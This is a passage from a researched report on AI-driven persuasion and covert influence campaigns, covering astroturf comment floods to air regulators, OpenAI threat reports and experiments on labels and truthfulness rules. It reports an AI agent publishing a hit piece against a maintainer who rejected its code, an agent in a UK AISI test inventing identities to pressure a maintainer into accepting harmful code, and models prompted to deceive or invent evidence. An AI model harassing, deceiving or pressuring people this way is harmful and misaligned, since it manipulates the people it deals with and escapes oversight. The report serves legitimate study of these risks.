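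The profiling instructions make the lack of consent look worse. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes a prompt that falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

The university first told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It also wrote that the project had yielded important insights, that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal", and that suppressing publication would therefore be disproportionate. Within days, after the public reaction, it announced that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish.

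Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to stricter review* (2025) reports that the ethics committee reviewed the study in April 2024. The committee called it exceptionally challenging and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers maintained that the committee had approved their approach and had accepted that prior consent was impractical. The committee now plans stricter reviews and wants to coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

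Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers.

### What deception costs and what it can reveal

The university judged the risks minimal, but it seems to have considered only harm to individuals, and even that is hard to assess. A rape survivor who confides in a supposed fellow survivor may be badly hurt to learn that the person never existed. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that research participants must be informed of even low risks.

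The experiment also damaged members' trust in the forum, which is hard to restore. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab asks whether members will still trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that he had valued the forum as a "safe human place". He felt violated by the experiment, though he thought the researchers had meant well.

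Other researchers may also face restrictions as a result. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research points out that companies have used earlier scandals as a reason to restrict outside research while continuing to experiment on their own users. The Coalition suspects that companies are running many more unethical AI experiments with less oversight, and calls for rules that would let people know when someone has experimented on them.

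The experiment also had little scientific value. Because the researchers withdrew the paper, no journal will review it, and its most striking result, the comparison with human comments, remains the least certain. A community that has been deceived will probably be less willing to help with a better study. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView say they are glad to give data and help to researchers who ask first.

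The other experiments also involved some deception, but to a lesser degree. Kreps and Kriner emailed legislators letters from constituents who did not exist, and each email took up at most a few minutes of an office's time. Donati and Song did not tell people that software was hiding their comments, and they adjusted the comment and share counts under their posts, but nobody on Facebook confided in an invented person.

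Researchers can answer many of the same questions with less deception. They can test arguments on an archived copy of a forum, which the moderators point out OpenAI did with r/ChangeMyView, but they can't see how the original poster would have reacted to a new reply. They can recruit volunteers to test whether a false identity makes an argument more persuasive, then explain the deception afterwards. They can also ask participants to consent to seeing persuasive material and withhold only the topic, as Velez and colleagues did.

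None of these designs shows how people treat AI accounts they haven't been warned about. A forum could ask its members to accept that, for the next six months, some accounts might be AI, but those who agreed would be more alert than usual, and the most distrustful would probably leave. The Zurich researchers were right that studying this question requires people who don't know AI accounts are present. Researchers who don't deceive people themselves can study it only after someone else has run a covert campaign, and they usually have to work with incomplete records and no control group.

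## Case reports: a flooded regulator, two pressured programmers and covert campaigns

A campaign against an air-quality rule in Southern California is a real counterpart to the forty emails in the councillor's inbox. Nobody has established who wrote the campaign's emails, who paid for them, or how many of the supposed senders had agreed to them.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. They estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The district's board usually receives a handful of public comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules. In June 2025,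 the board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

The Los Angeles Times later used public records requests to trace the comments to CiviClick, a company in Washington, DC, and district staff confirmed the finding, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of the newspaper's report. CiviClick sells software for advocacy campaigns and advertises it as AI-powered. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, had already taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored article in a trade magazine. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the same magazine that the company had approached more than half a million people from its database of advocates.

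If each of them sent at most one message, about 4 per cent responded. That is a higher response rate than campaign chatbots got in the midterms, but signing a ready-made email takes less effort than having a conversation, and people in a database of advocates have probably done it before. Twenty thousand real responses is therefore believable, so the volume alone is not evidence of forgery.

Asking the senders gives better, though still limited, evidence. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that district staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. If the five were a random sample, the 95 per cent interval for the share of unknowing senders would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. But the other 167 people didn't answer, and someone who had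 never heard of the rules might be more likely to delete a query from an air agency, or more likely to answer it. The replies suggest that some names appeared without their owners' knowledge, unless those three people had forgotten.

Staff also found an email that thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written, and several messages sent from one CiviClick address under different people's names. Neither finding proves much, because the mistake about the executive officer could have come from a careless person, a template or a language model, and software that sends emails on behalf of supporters might well use a single address.

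It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. The reprint's headline calls them AI-generated, but the article says AI's role in the campaign is not clear. Clevinger has since told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick did not use AI in this campaign, although it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district reviewed the emails' language and metadata and found them suspect, but did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails.

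Consent is arguably a more important question than authorship, though much of the public argument has been about authorship. A resident whose name appears on a letter she never approved has the same complaint whether a consultant or a language model wrote it, and the board gets the same false impression of her opinion. SB 1159, a bill in the California Senate, would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments, but it would not obviously cover a letter that a human wrote and sent in a stranger's name.

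In March 2026, 22 state and local elected officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun by mid-March. Klink says CiviClick told people what the rules would cost them and made it easy to contact the board. He did not answer questions about who paid. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules, but this connection doesn't show who funded the emails.

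### Why the vote proves little

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said in the sponsored article that CiviClick's platform "made the ultimate difference". Klink has an obvious interest in saying so. The insiders may well be right. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so even a small influence from the emails could have mattered.

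But the board was under a lot of other pressure. Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The gas company and its allies had encouraged mayors to send letters and testify. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings, and a US attorney had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of them worried about the cost. A member could have voted no for any of these reasons, or because they thought the rules were bad.

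Donati and Song could measure the effect of hostile comments on Facebook because who saw them was random. Every member of the air board faced the same flood of emails, so there is no comparison group. Testimony from a member who had changed their mind would help, though people are not very good at knowing what persuaded them.

A smaller campaign further north raises the same difficulty. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that San Francisco Bay Area regulators received dozens of emails against a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The Bay Area Council, a business advocacy group, had paid a software company that uses AI, and the company sent at least 85 of the emails. In spring 2026 the regulators' staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. The oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in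 the same quarter as the campaign, but the Council did not answer when Green asked what the money was for. Takemura adds that ten people whose names appeared on comments in the Bay Area denied sending them.

If those 85 letters helped to delay the rule, they did so with less than half a per cent of the volume that CiviClick delivered in Los Angeles. Small campaigns are also harder to notice. In North Carolina, two county commissioners discovered a problem with emails supporting a gas pipeline only because they wrote back to constituents, who didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

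Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator behind SB 1159, told Planning Magazine that public comment has always taken some effort, which showed officials how much people cared. Officials lose this information when software removes the effort, even if every sender is real and sincere. Plummer expects that officials will trust all comments less as a result, and that any checks they add will discourage some of the residents they want to hear from.

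### An AI agent's attack on a maintainer

Much of the world's free software depends on maintainers, often volunteers, who accept or reject changes that other people propose. Like officials, they have to make decisions while strangers write to them. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it, and the agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him.

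Most of what is known comes from Shambaugh's own investigation, published on The Shamblog as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through its own online accounts with little supervision. Activity records from GitHub, the site where programmers share and review code, show the agent working day and night from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch, and an apology followed before the stretch ended.

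Days later, someone said anonymously that they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. They said they had usually sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want", and had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. After the criticism began, they told the agent to act more professionally. They did not explain why they left it running for six more days.

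The operator also published the instructions that defined the agent's personality. They described it as a "scientific programming God" and directed it to have strong opinions, not to stand down if it was right, and not to be an asshole. They included no instruction to harass anyone, and Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

Shambaugh has put odds on three explanations:

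| Explanation | Odds |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval | 75% |
| The operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% |
| A person wrote it while posing as an agent, or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% |

The evidence against a human impostor is strong. The posts drew on a lot of research and appeared faster than a person could have written them, and few people keep up regular activity for 59 hours. But an agent acting on orders would have left almost the same trail, since typing an order takes a few seconds. Shambaugh's case against an order relies largely on the operator's word, the agent's comment that guidance came only afterwards, and the agent's behaviour. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. The operator is anonymous, would rather look careless than malicious, and could have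 made up the instructions. Odds of 75 per cent therefore seem slightly too favourable to the operator, though the evidence doesn't support a better figure.

Even if nobody ordered the attack, it is unclear where the combative instructions came from. The operator may have written them, since some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human. But the agent may have added some itself, since OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own instructions and the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" had appeared.

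Shambaugh thinks the degree of autonomy matters mainly to safety researchers, because either explanation means that personalised harassment is now cheap and hard to trace. He also calls it effective, but his own case supports that claim less well. He recognised straight away that the author was an AI agent, so he did not fear that an obsessive stranger was targeting him. He had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and he had time to draft a public reply the same day. He believes this limited the damage, and he doubts the next thousand targets will be so well prepared.

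A reporter at the technology site Ars Technica used AI while covering the story and published invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. The site and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

The post about Shambaugh was personalised pressure of a different type from the message to the nurse. The message gives the nurse a reason to want the tax, whereas the post threatened Shambaugh's reputation if he kept rejecting the code, without giving him any new reason to think the code was good. None of the experiments on tailoring measured how people respond to this kind of threat.

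### A test that reached a real maintainer

Five months later, an AI agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used several invented identities to press another maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. This was the most serious incident while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge.

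According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the conditions differed from those ordinary customers get. In 10 of 122 runs with seven models, agents took unsanctioned actions towards real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions belonged to a single connected effort, so the Mythos rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere.

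Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to do so. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, but similar behaviour also occurred when the instructions were correct. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. When it published the report, it could not say how far the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people.

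The invented identities formed a very small synthetic consensus, aimed at one person with the power to decide. It may have failed because the maintainer could examine the code directly, whereas the air board had to infer public opinion partly from the emails. One refusal can't show how well people resist such pressure in general, and a maintainer who gave in to it might never find out that the approved code was harmful.

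### What covert campaigns have used models for

Governments and their contractors have been running covert influence campaigns for much longer than this. The most detailed public evidence on how they use language models comes from the companies that make the models, since they can read what a banned user typed. Five campaigns that OpenAI exposed between June and October 2026 give a fair idea of the range:

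| Campaign and origin | Some uses of ChatGPT | Reach found |
|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon", China | Comments and images from fake Americans who blamed data centres for electricity prices | No meaningful spread beyond its own activity |
| "Tech and Tariffs", China | Batches of short comments and cartoons against US technology policy | Little or no visible engagement with most posts |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | Social media posts promoting a supposed Israel-based group of experts | Relatively small audiences |
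| "Dark Clark", Russia | Internal reports, fake leaked documents, scripts for audio recordings | Fact-checks and official denials |
| "Bogus Bylines", Iran | Improving articles, pitching them to editors, writing comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |

The two Chinese campaigns most closely match the worry about easily produced text. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who ordered comments in bulk, specified a short length and a casual tone, and posted the results from fake accounts. The data centre campaign joined an existing American debate and linked to real news stories about power prices, so its comments could have been mostly true while still deceiving readers about who was behind them.

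Much of the help that the operators of the data centre campaign asked for was routine, such as formatting spreadsheets, automating logins and polishing reports about their own activities. One report included advice to give each fake Facebook account a believable daily life and have the accounts interact, so that their support for one another looked natural. This resembles the early stages of the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues forecast, but people still did much of the planning and posting.

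OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. "Tech and Tariffs" scored 1, for activity on one platform with no sign of wider spread. CyberScoop reports that the data centre campaign scored 2, and points out that OpenAI has a stake in the debate because it wants to build data centres. OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving opposition to them.

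OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate effort with a similarly small audience. Besides generated posts, it included the International Burke Institute, which had a website full of copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good.

### The campaign that spread furthest

The Russian campaign in Latin America is an exception to this pattern of small audiences. OpenAI rated it 5, the highest rating for any campaign the company has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, but also seems to have meddled in politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators secretly controlled a research organisation called the Social Research Center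 and hired local people to work for it. OpenAI believes these employees did not know who they were working for.

ChatGPT seems to have written little of what the public saw. The operators mostly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to produce campaign material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the center's published work seemed to be original research by its employees. The operators also used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and audio scripts, some of which circulated online. At least some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough for fact-checkers and officials to respond.

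A rating of 5 therefore shows that a campaign that used AI can spread widely, but not that AI was the reason or that anybody believed the claims. The scale measures spread, and an official denial spreads a story further while telling many people that it is false. Operators also have good reason to exaggerate their success to superiors, so their reports need outside confirmation.

The Iranian campaign allows a rough comparison of two methods. Its operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. They also invented seven journalists and pitched articles to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, the pitches led to nearly 100 articles, including republished ones, an average of six or seven a month. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, though one had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook. It is unknown how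 many of those followers read the articles, but the pitches clearly reached more people than the comments did.

Persuading an editor, like persuading the councillor, gives a campaign access to an audience or a decision that thousands of comments might not win. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* groups the Russian and Iranian campaigns together because both hid behind fronts that looked independent. The company found that they closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work now easier.

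Follower and view counts can mislead in either direction. In August 2025, the X account of "Stop News", a campaign that OpenAI had already reported on in 2024, still had only 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The campaign's YouTube videos, which used an AI newsreader, had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them.

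### Where are the large effects?

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked as well outside experiments as in them, its results would be visible by now. Part of his evidence is OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns. None of the five campaigns in it rated above 2, and many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

That evidence was already out of date when he published it in November 2026, because OpenAI had reported the campaign with a rating of 5 a month earlier. The newer case weakens his claim that such operations never gain real audiences. It weakens his argument about persuasion less, because the campaign relied more on employees, forged documents and other old methods than on a model's ability to argue.

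Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, the Republicans should have gained from a late swing that the polls partly missed. But he notes that polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

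This would rule out a very large effect, but probably not a moderate one. Ninety per cent of $187 million is $168 million. At $100 per persuaded voter, the figure for ordinary advertisements in the earlier cost study, that would persuade about 1.7 million people. If 110 million people voted, the effect would be roughly 1.5 percentage points, which a four-point polling error could easily hide. The Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Viewers can also ignore an advertisement made with AI, as they can any other, so the result is weak evidence about long conversations or messages written for one reader.

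His third example comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that found several hundred fake accounts arguing for Nvidia's right to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that a slogan from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind. He may be right about any single post, but several hundred accounts can create a synthetic consensus. A reader who would never be persuaded by a stranger's slogan might still conclude that many people oppose export controls.

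Simon's argument about scarce attention depends less on counting failures. He adds that changing a view someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention, and he expects both limits to apply to good uses too, such as chatbots that help people stop smoking. This suggests a test, because a health service has no reason to hide a successful campaign. If chatbots remain much better at changing minds in experiments than in openly run health programmes, secrecy can't explain the difference.

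Linch reaches a similar conclusion with more doubt. His best guess is that AI's overall ability to persuade is between that of an ordinary person and that of an ordinary professional, which is lower than the experiments alone would suggest. But he also thinks experiments might underestimate it, because most laboratory studies forbid lying about identity, which a real manipulator would do freely. GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile of human writers on the forum r/ChangeMyView when contractors rated its arguments in a test by OpenAI, while the Zurich researchers' covert accounts, which lied freely about who they were, reached the 98th. The two percentiles measure different things, though, and the Zurich system picked each reply from 16 drafts, so lying may explain only part of the gap.

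The main reply to Simon and Tadepalli is that tailored influence is hard to detect. A poll or an election result can reveal a large national swing, but not the effect of private messages to one voter or one councillor. AI companies' threat reports have similar gaps. In a report on a campaign called "Vague Focus", OpenAI rated the public side at the low end of category 2 but had too little evidence to assess the covert side, which included attempts to deceive people individually. OpenAI also can't see what operators do with models they run on their own computers, and it reported in 2026 that China's strategy for such operations emphasises running models this way.

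The California emails show that detecting a covert campaign can depend on luck and boasting. The district noticed something because it received 20,000 messages when it expected fewer than ten, and the consultant had advertised his success in a magazine. A campaign of 50 emails whose author kept quiet would probably have gone unnoticed.

This reply doesn't work for every claim about AI persuasion, because missing evidence counts heavily against effects that people would be likely to notice. Suppose, using invented figures, that there were an 80 per cent chance of someone detecting a large effect on a national election, but only a 5 per cent chance of someone detecting a faked consensus in a town council's post. Finding no trace of either should then reduce the odds of the national effect to a fifth of what they were, but the odds of the faked consensus only to 95 per cent of what they were,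 so people who already suspected the faked consensus would have little reason to change their minds.

Tadepalli's evidence is therefore most convincing about national politics, where pollsters, journalists and opponents are looking for a swing, and least convincing about decisions that depend on one or two people and that hardly anyone follows. Those who believe that AI is already influencing such decisions still have to show it. They have produced few cases beyond some local disputes over gas heaters and pipelines, in which AI's role is mostly unproven.

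## Experiments on warnings, labels and truthfulness rules

Covert campaigns are hard to detect, so it would help if people could resist persuasion even when a campaign goes undetected. Labelling AI-written text is an easy way to attempt this, but labels have had very little effect in experiments.

### Saying that it is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was labelled as the work of an expert AI model for some participants and of a human policy expert for others, while the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points (interval −1.7 to 2.0), so it is unlikely to have removed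 even a fifth of it. Nearly 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

Labels do no better in live conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one, which appeared on a card before the chat and a banner throughout. The label probably failed because it told participants nothing new. In every group, 98 to 99 per cent said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

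It is less clear what happens when people believe they are talking to a human. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. GPT-4o was about equally persuasive whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as an "expert". However, only 45 per cent of the people who talked to the "expert" clearly described it as human afterwards, and 21 per cent suspected an AI.

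Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when it was labelled as an AI, although they had expected the label to help because people would feel less threatened by a machine. Among 554 people, the chatbot reduced confidence in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory by 7 points with the AI label and by 13 when it posed as a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The true gap may be smaller, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and the more trusting people who remained may have been easier to persuade.

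Other experiments do find that people are more open to an opposing view from an AI. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes four such experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Everyone read the same argument against their own position, and those who thought an AI had written it were more willing to consider it. They saw the AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Being willing to consider an argument is a weaker outcome than changing one's mind, but an AI label could evidently make some people less wary. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that in debates run by Salvi and colleagues, people who thought their opponent was an AI also moved further towards the opponent's view. This is only a correlation, and being persuaded may have influenced their guess about who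 the opponent was.

These studies may have found different results because people's views of AI vary by topic and are changing. The participants in Ballot and colleagues' study, who had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine, saw the AI as *less* neutral than the supposed human.

None of these experiments tested a synthetic consensus, where labels might matter more. A label would not weaken the argument about the bus route, but forty AI labels might make the councillor wonder whether forty people had really written to her. She needs to know how many people are behind the emails, and the labels don't show that. Emails from forty real residents who asked a chatbot for help would have the same labels, so she could still be misled.

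### Saying what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Opinions in this group shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. These participants stayed in the conversation slightly longer than those who saw no label, and reported more disagreement with what they read. Since everyone had to complete two exchanges, the experiment can't show how many people would have closed the chat on seeing the instructions.

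They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. A campaign therefore has good reason not to make such a disclosure voluntarily, and if forced to, it may describe its purpose misleadingly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want binding, auditable disclosures.

Warnings can also come from someone other than the persuader. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a four-sentence notice about language models in general. It explained that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the shift in opinion by 48 per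 cent, with an interval from 37 to 60 per cent. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference.

The warnings clearly helped, but the figure of 48 per cent is less certain than its interval suggests. The average reduction was 2.1 points, and people without a warning moved by 8.4 points on average, which would make the reduction only a quarter. The two calculations average the results differently, and the 8.4 is itself very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. The percentage could also be too low. The chatbot nearly always argued against a person's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time even if nobody has persuaded them. This would inflate the shift in both groups without changing the difference between them, so the warnings would have removed a larger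 share of the real persuasion.

The wording of a warning seems to matter a great deal. In an experiment described below, DiGiuseppe and Robison showed some participants an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools". The notice had no detectable effect, and it is unlikely to have reduced persuasion by more than about 17 per cent. The successful warnings described a motive rather than a flaw. People may already expect a chatbot to make mistakes, but not expect it to have been told to persuade them. This explanation relies on comparing separate experiments on different topics, so it needs a direct test.

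Each of these warnings appeared just before a single conversation. People who see the same notice every day may stop reading it. A daily notice might still help against subtle persuasion by an everyday assistant, which users in the eight-week stealth experiment noticed only slightly.

### Warnings against accurate information

People who resist a chatbot's arguments may resist its sound arguments too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk briefly with GPT-4.1 about an economic belief that they held but most academic economists reject. One such belief was that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for US citizens. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the economists' view without deceiving anyone.

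Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read a stronger warning that also included details of the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 with the milder one and 0.86 with the stronger one. The milder warning weakened the correction by 23 per cent and the stronger one by 28 per cent. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34 per cent gave it up entirely without a warning, compared with 22 per cent after the stronger one.

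People who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. They also trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards. Orchinik and Rand found no clear loss of general trust from their warning, but did not test whether it made accurate corrections less effective.

The bias warnings themselves used selective truth to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison included only real facts and photographs, but Republicans read that Altman had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. A politician who dislikes chatbots' answers about tariffs could use the same method without showing that any particular answer was wrong.

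Whether a general warning does more good than harm depends on how much of what people hear from chatbots is misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that out of every ten conversations, nine each move someone 10 points towards the truth and one moves someone 10 points away from it. A warning that halves every effect would prevent 5 points of harm but lose 45 points of benefit. If most of the conversations were misleading, the same warning would do more good than harm. Ideally, a warning would make people better at telling good arguments from bad ones, which Orchinik and Rand name as a goal for later work.

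### Telling the model to be truthful

Changing the model avoids this trade-off if the change weakens only false arguments. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory in a conversation that typically lasted 5 to 10 minutes. A fact-checking model rated 91 per cent of the theories as false.

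The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared newer models. Except in the third experiment, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The table leaves out one of the newer models, GPT-5.2, which behaved very differently:

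| Model | Shift when arguing for the theory | Shift when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

Without the truthfulness rule, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them, and its ordinary safeguards made no clear difference. Participants in the first two experiments could not tell from the conversation which kind of chatbot they had. They rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as no more biased than the one that refuted it, and thought it gave better arguments and more new information.

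The truthfulness rule cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by roughly 60 per cent and left the refutations about as strong as before. Promotion fell partly because GPT-4o did not really try in 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory. In those conversations, it often set out the facts and then argued against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Even when the model did follow its instructions, it was only 64 per cent as persuasive as without the rule.

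This comparison is weaker than a randomised one, because Costello and colleagues recruited the third group separately and did not register that experiment in advance. The third group was also about 11 years younger on average, though this probably matters little, since age did not predict how easily people were persuaded. Within the third experiment, the researchers did randomly assign which side the chatbot took, and refuting a theory moved people more than twice as far as promoting it.

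GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had such a rule. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 per cent. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse. However, the other three models did what the researchers asked at least 88 per cent of the time, and a campaign could pick a different model or remove the safeguards from one it runs itself.

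Corrections worked even after the false claims had persuaded people. At the end of the first experiment, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot with the full transcript rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points and ended 6 points below where it had started. The second experiment gave a similar result. These conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came immediately and addressed exactly what each person had heard. The retired nurse would get no such correction unless she looked for one.

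In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, that share rose by only 4 to 9 points, and each of those increases could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, though none of them actually posted anything.

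### True sentences and false impressions

Even under the truthfulness rule, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. It could still choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. In the second experiment, among conversations in which the model promoted a conspiracy theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost exactly the average for all such conversations.

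An accuracy rule applies to each claim separately, so a chatbot can still give a false impression by choosing which true claims to make. The rule does make it somewhat harder to argue for a conspiracy theory, because a model limited to true evidence will often run out of it. But there are plenty of true things to say on both sides of the sales tax, so a truthful chatbot could tell the nurse about clinic hours without mentioning the roads. In the British experiments, the added false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, so a truthfulness rule would reduce the falsehoods the nurse hears but probably leave the chatbot nearly as persuasive.

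It would help the councillor even less, because the forty emails mislead her about how many people sent them without ever stating a number. A model might refuse to write forty letters from forty invented residents, because the request reveals the plan. But the property company could ask for one letter at a time, and each request would look like it came from a resident who wanted help with an email.

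### What EU law requires

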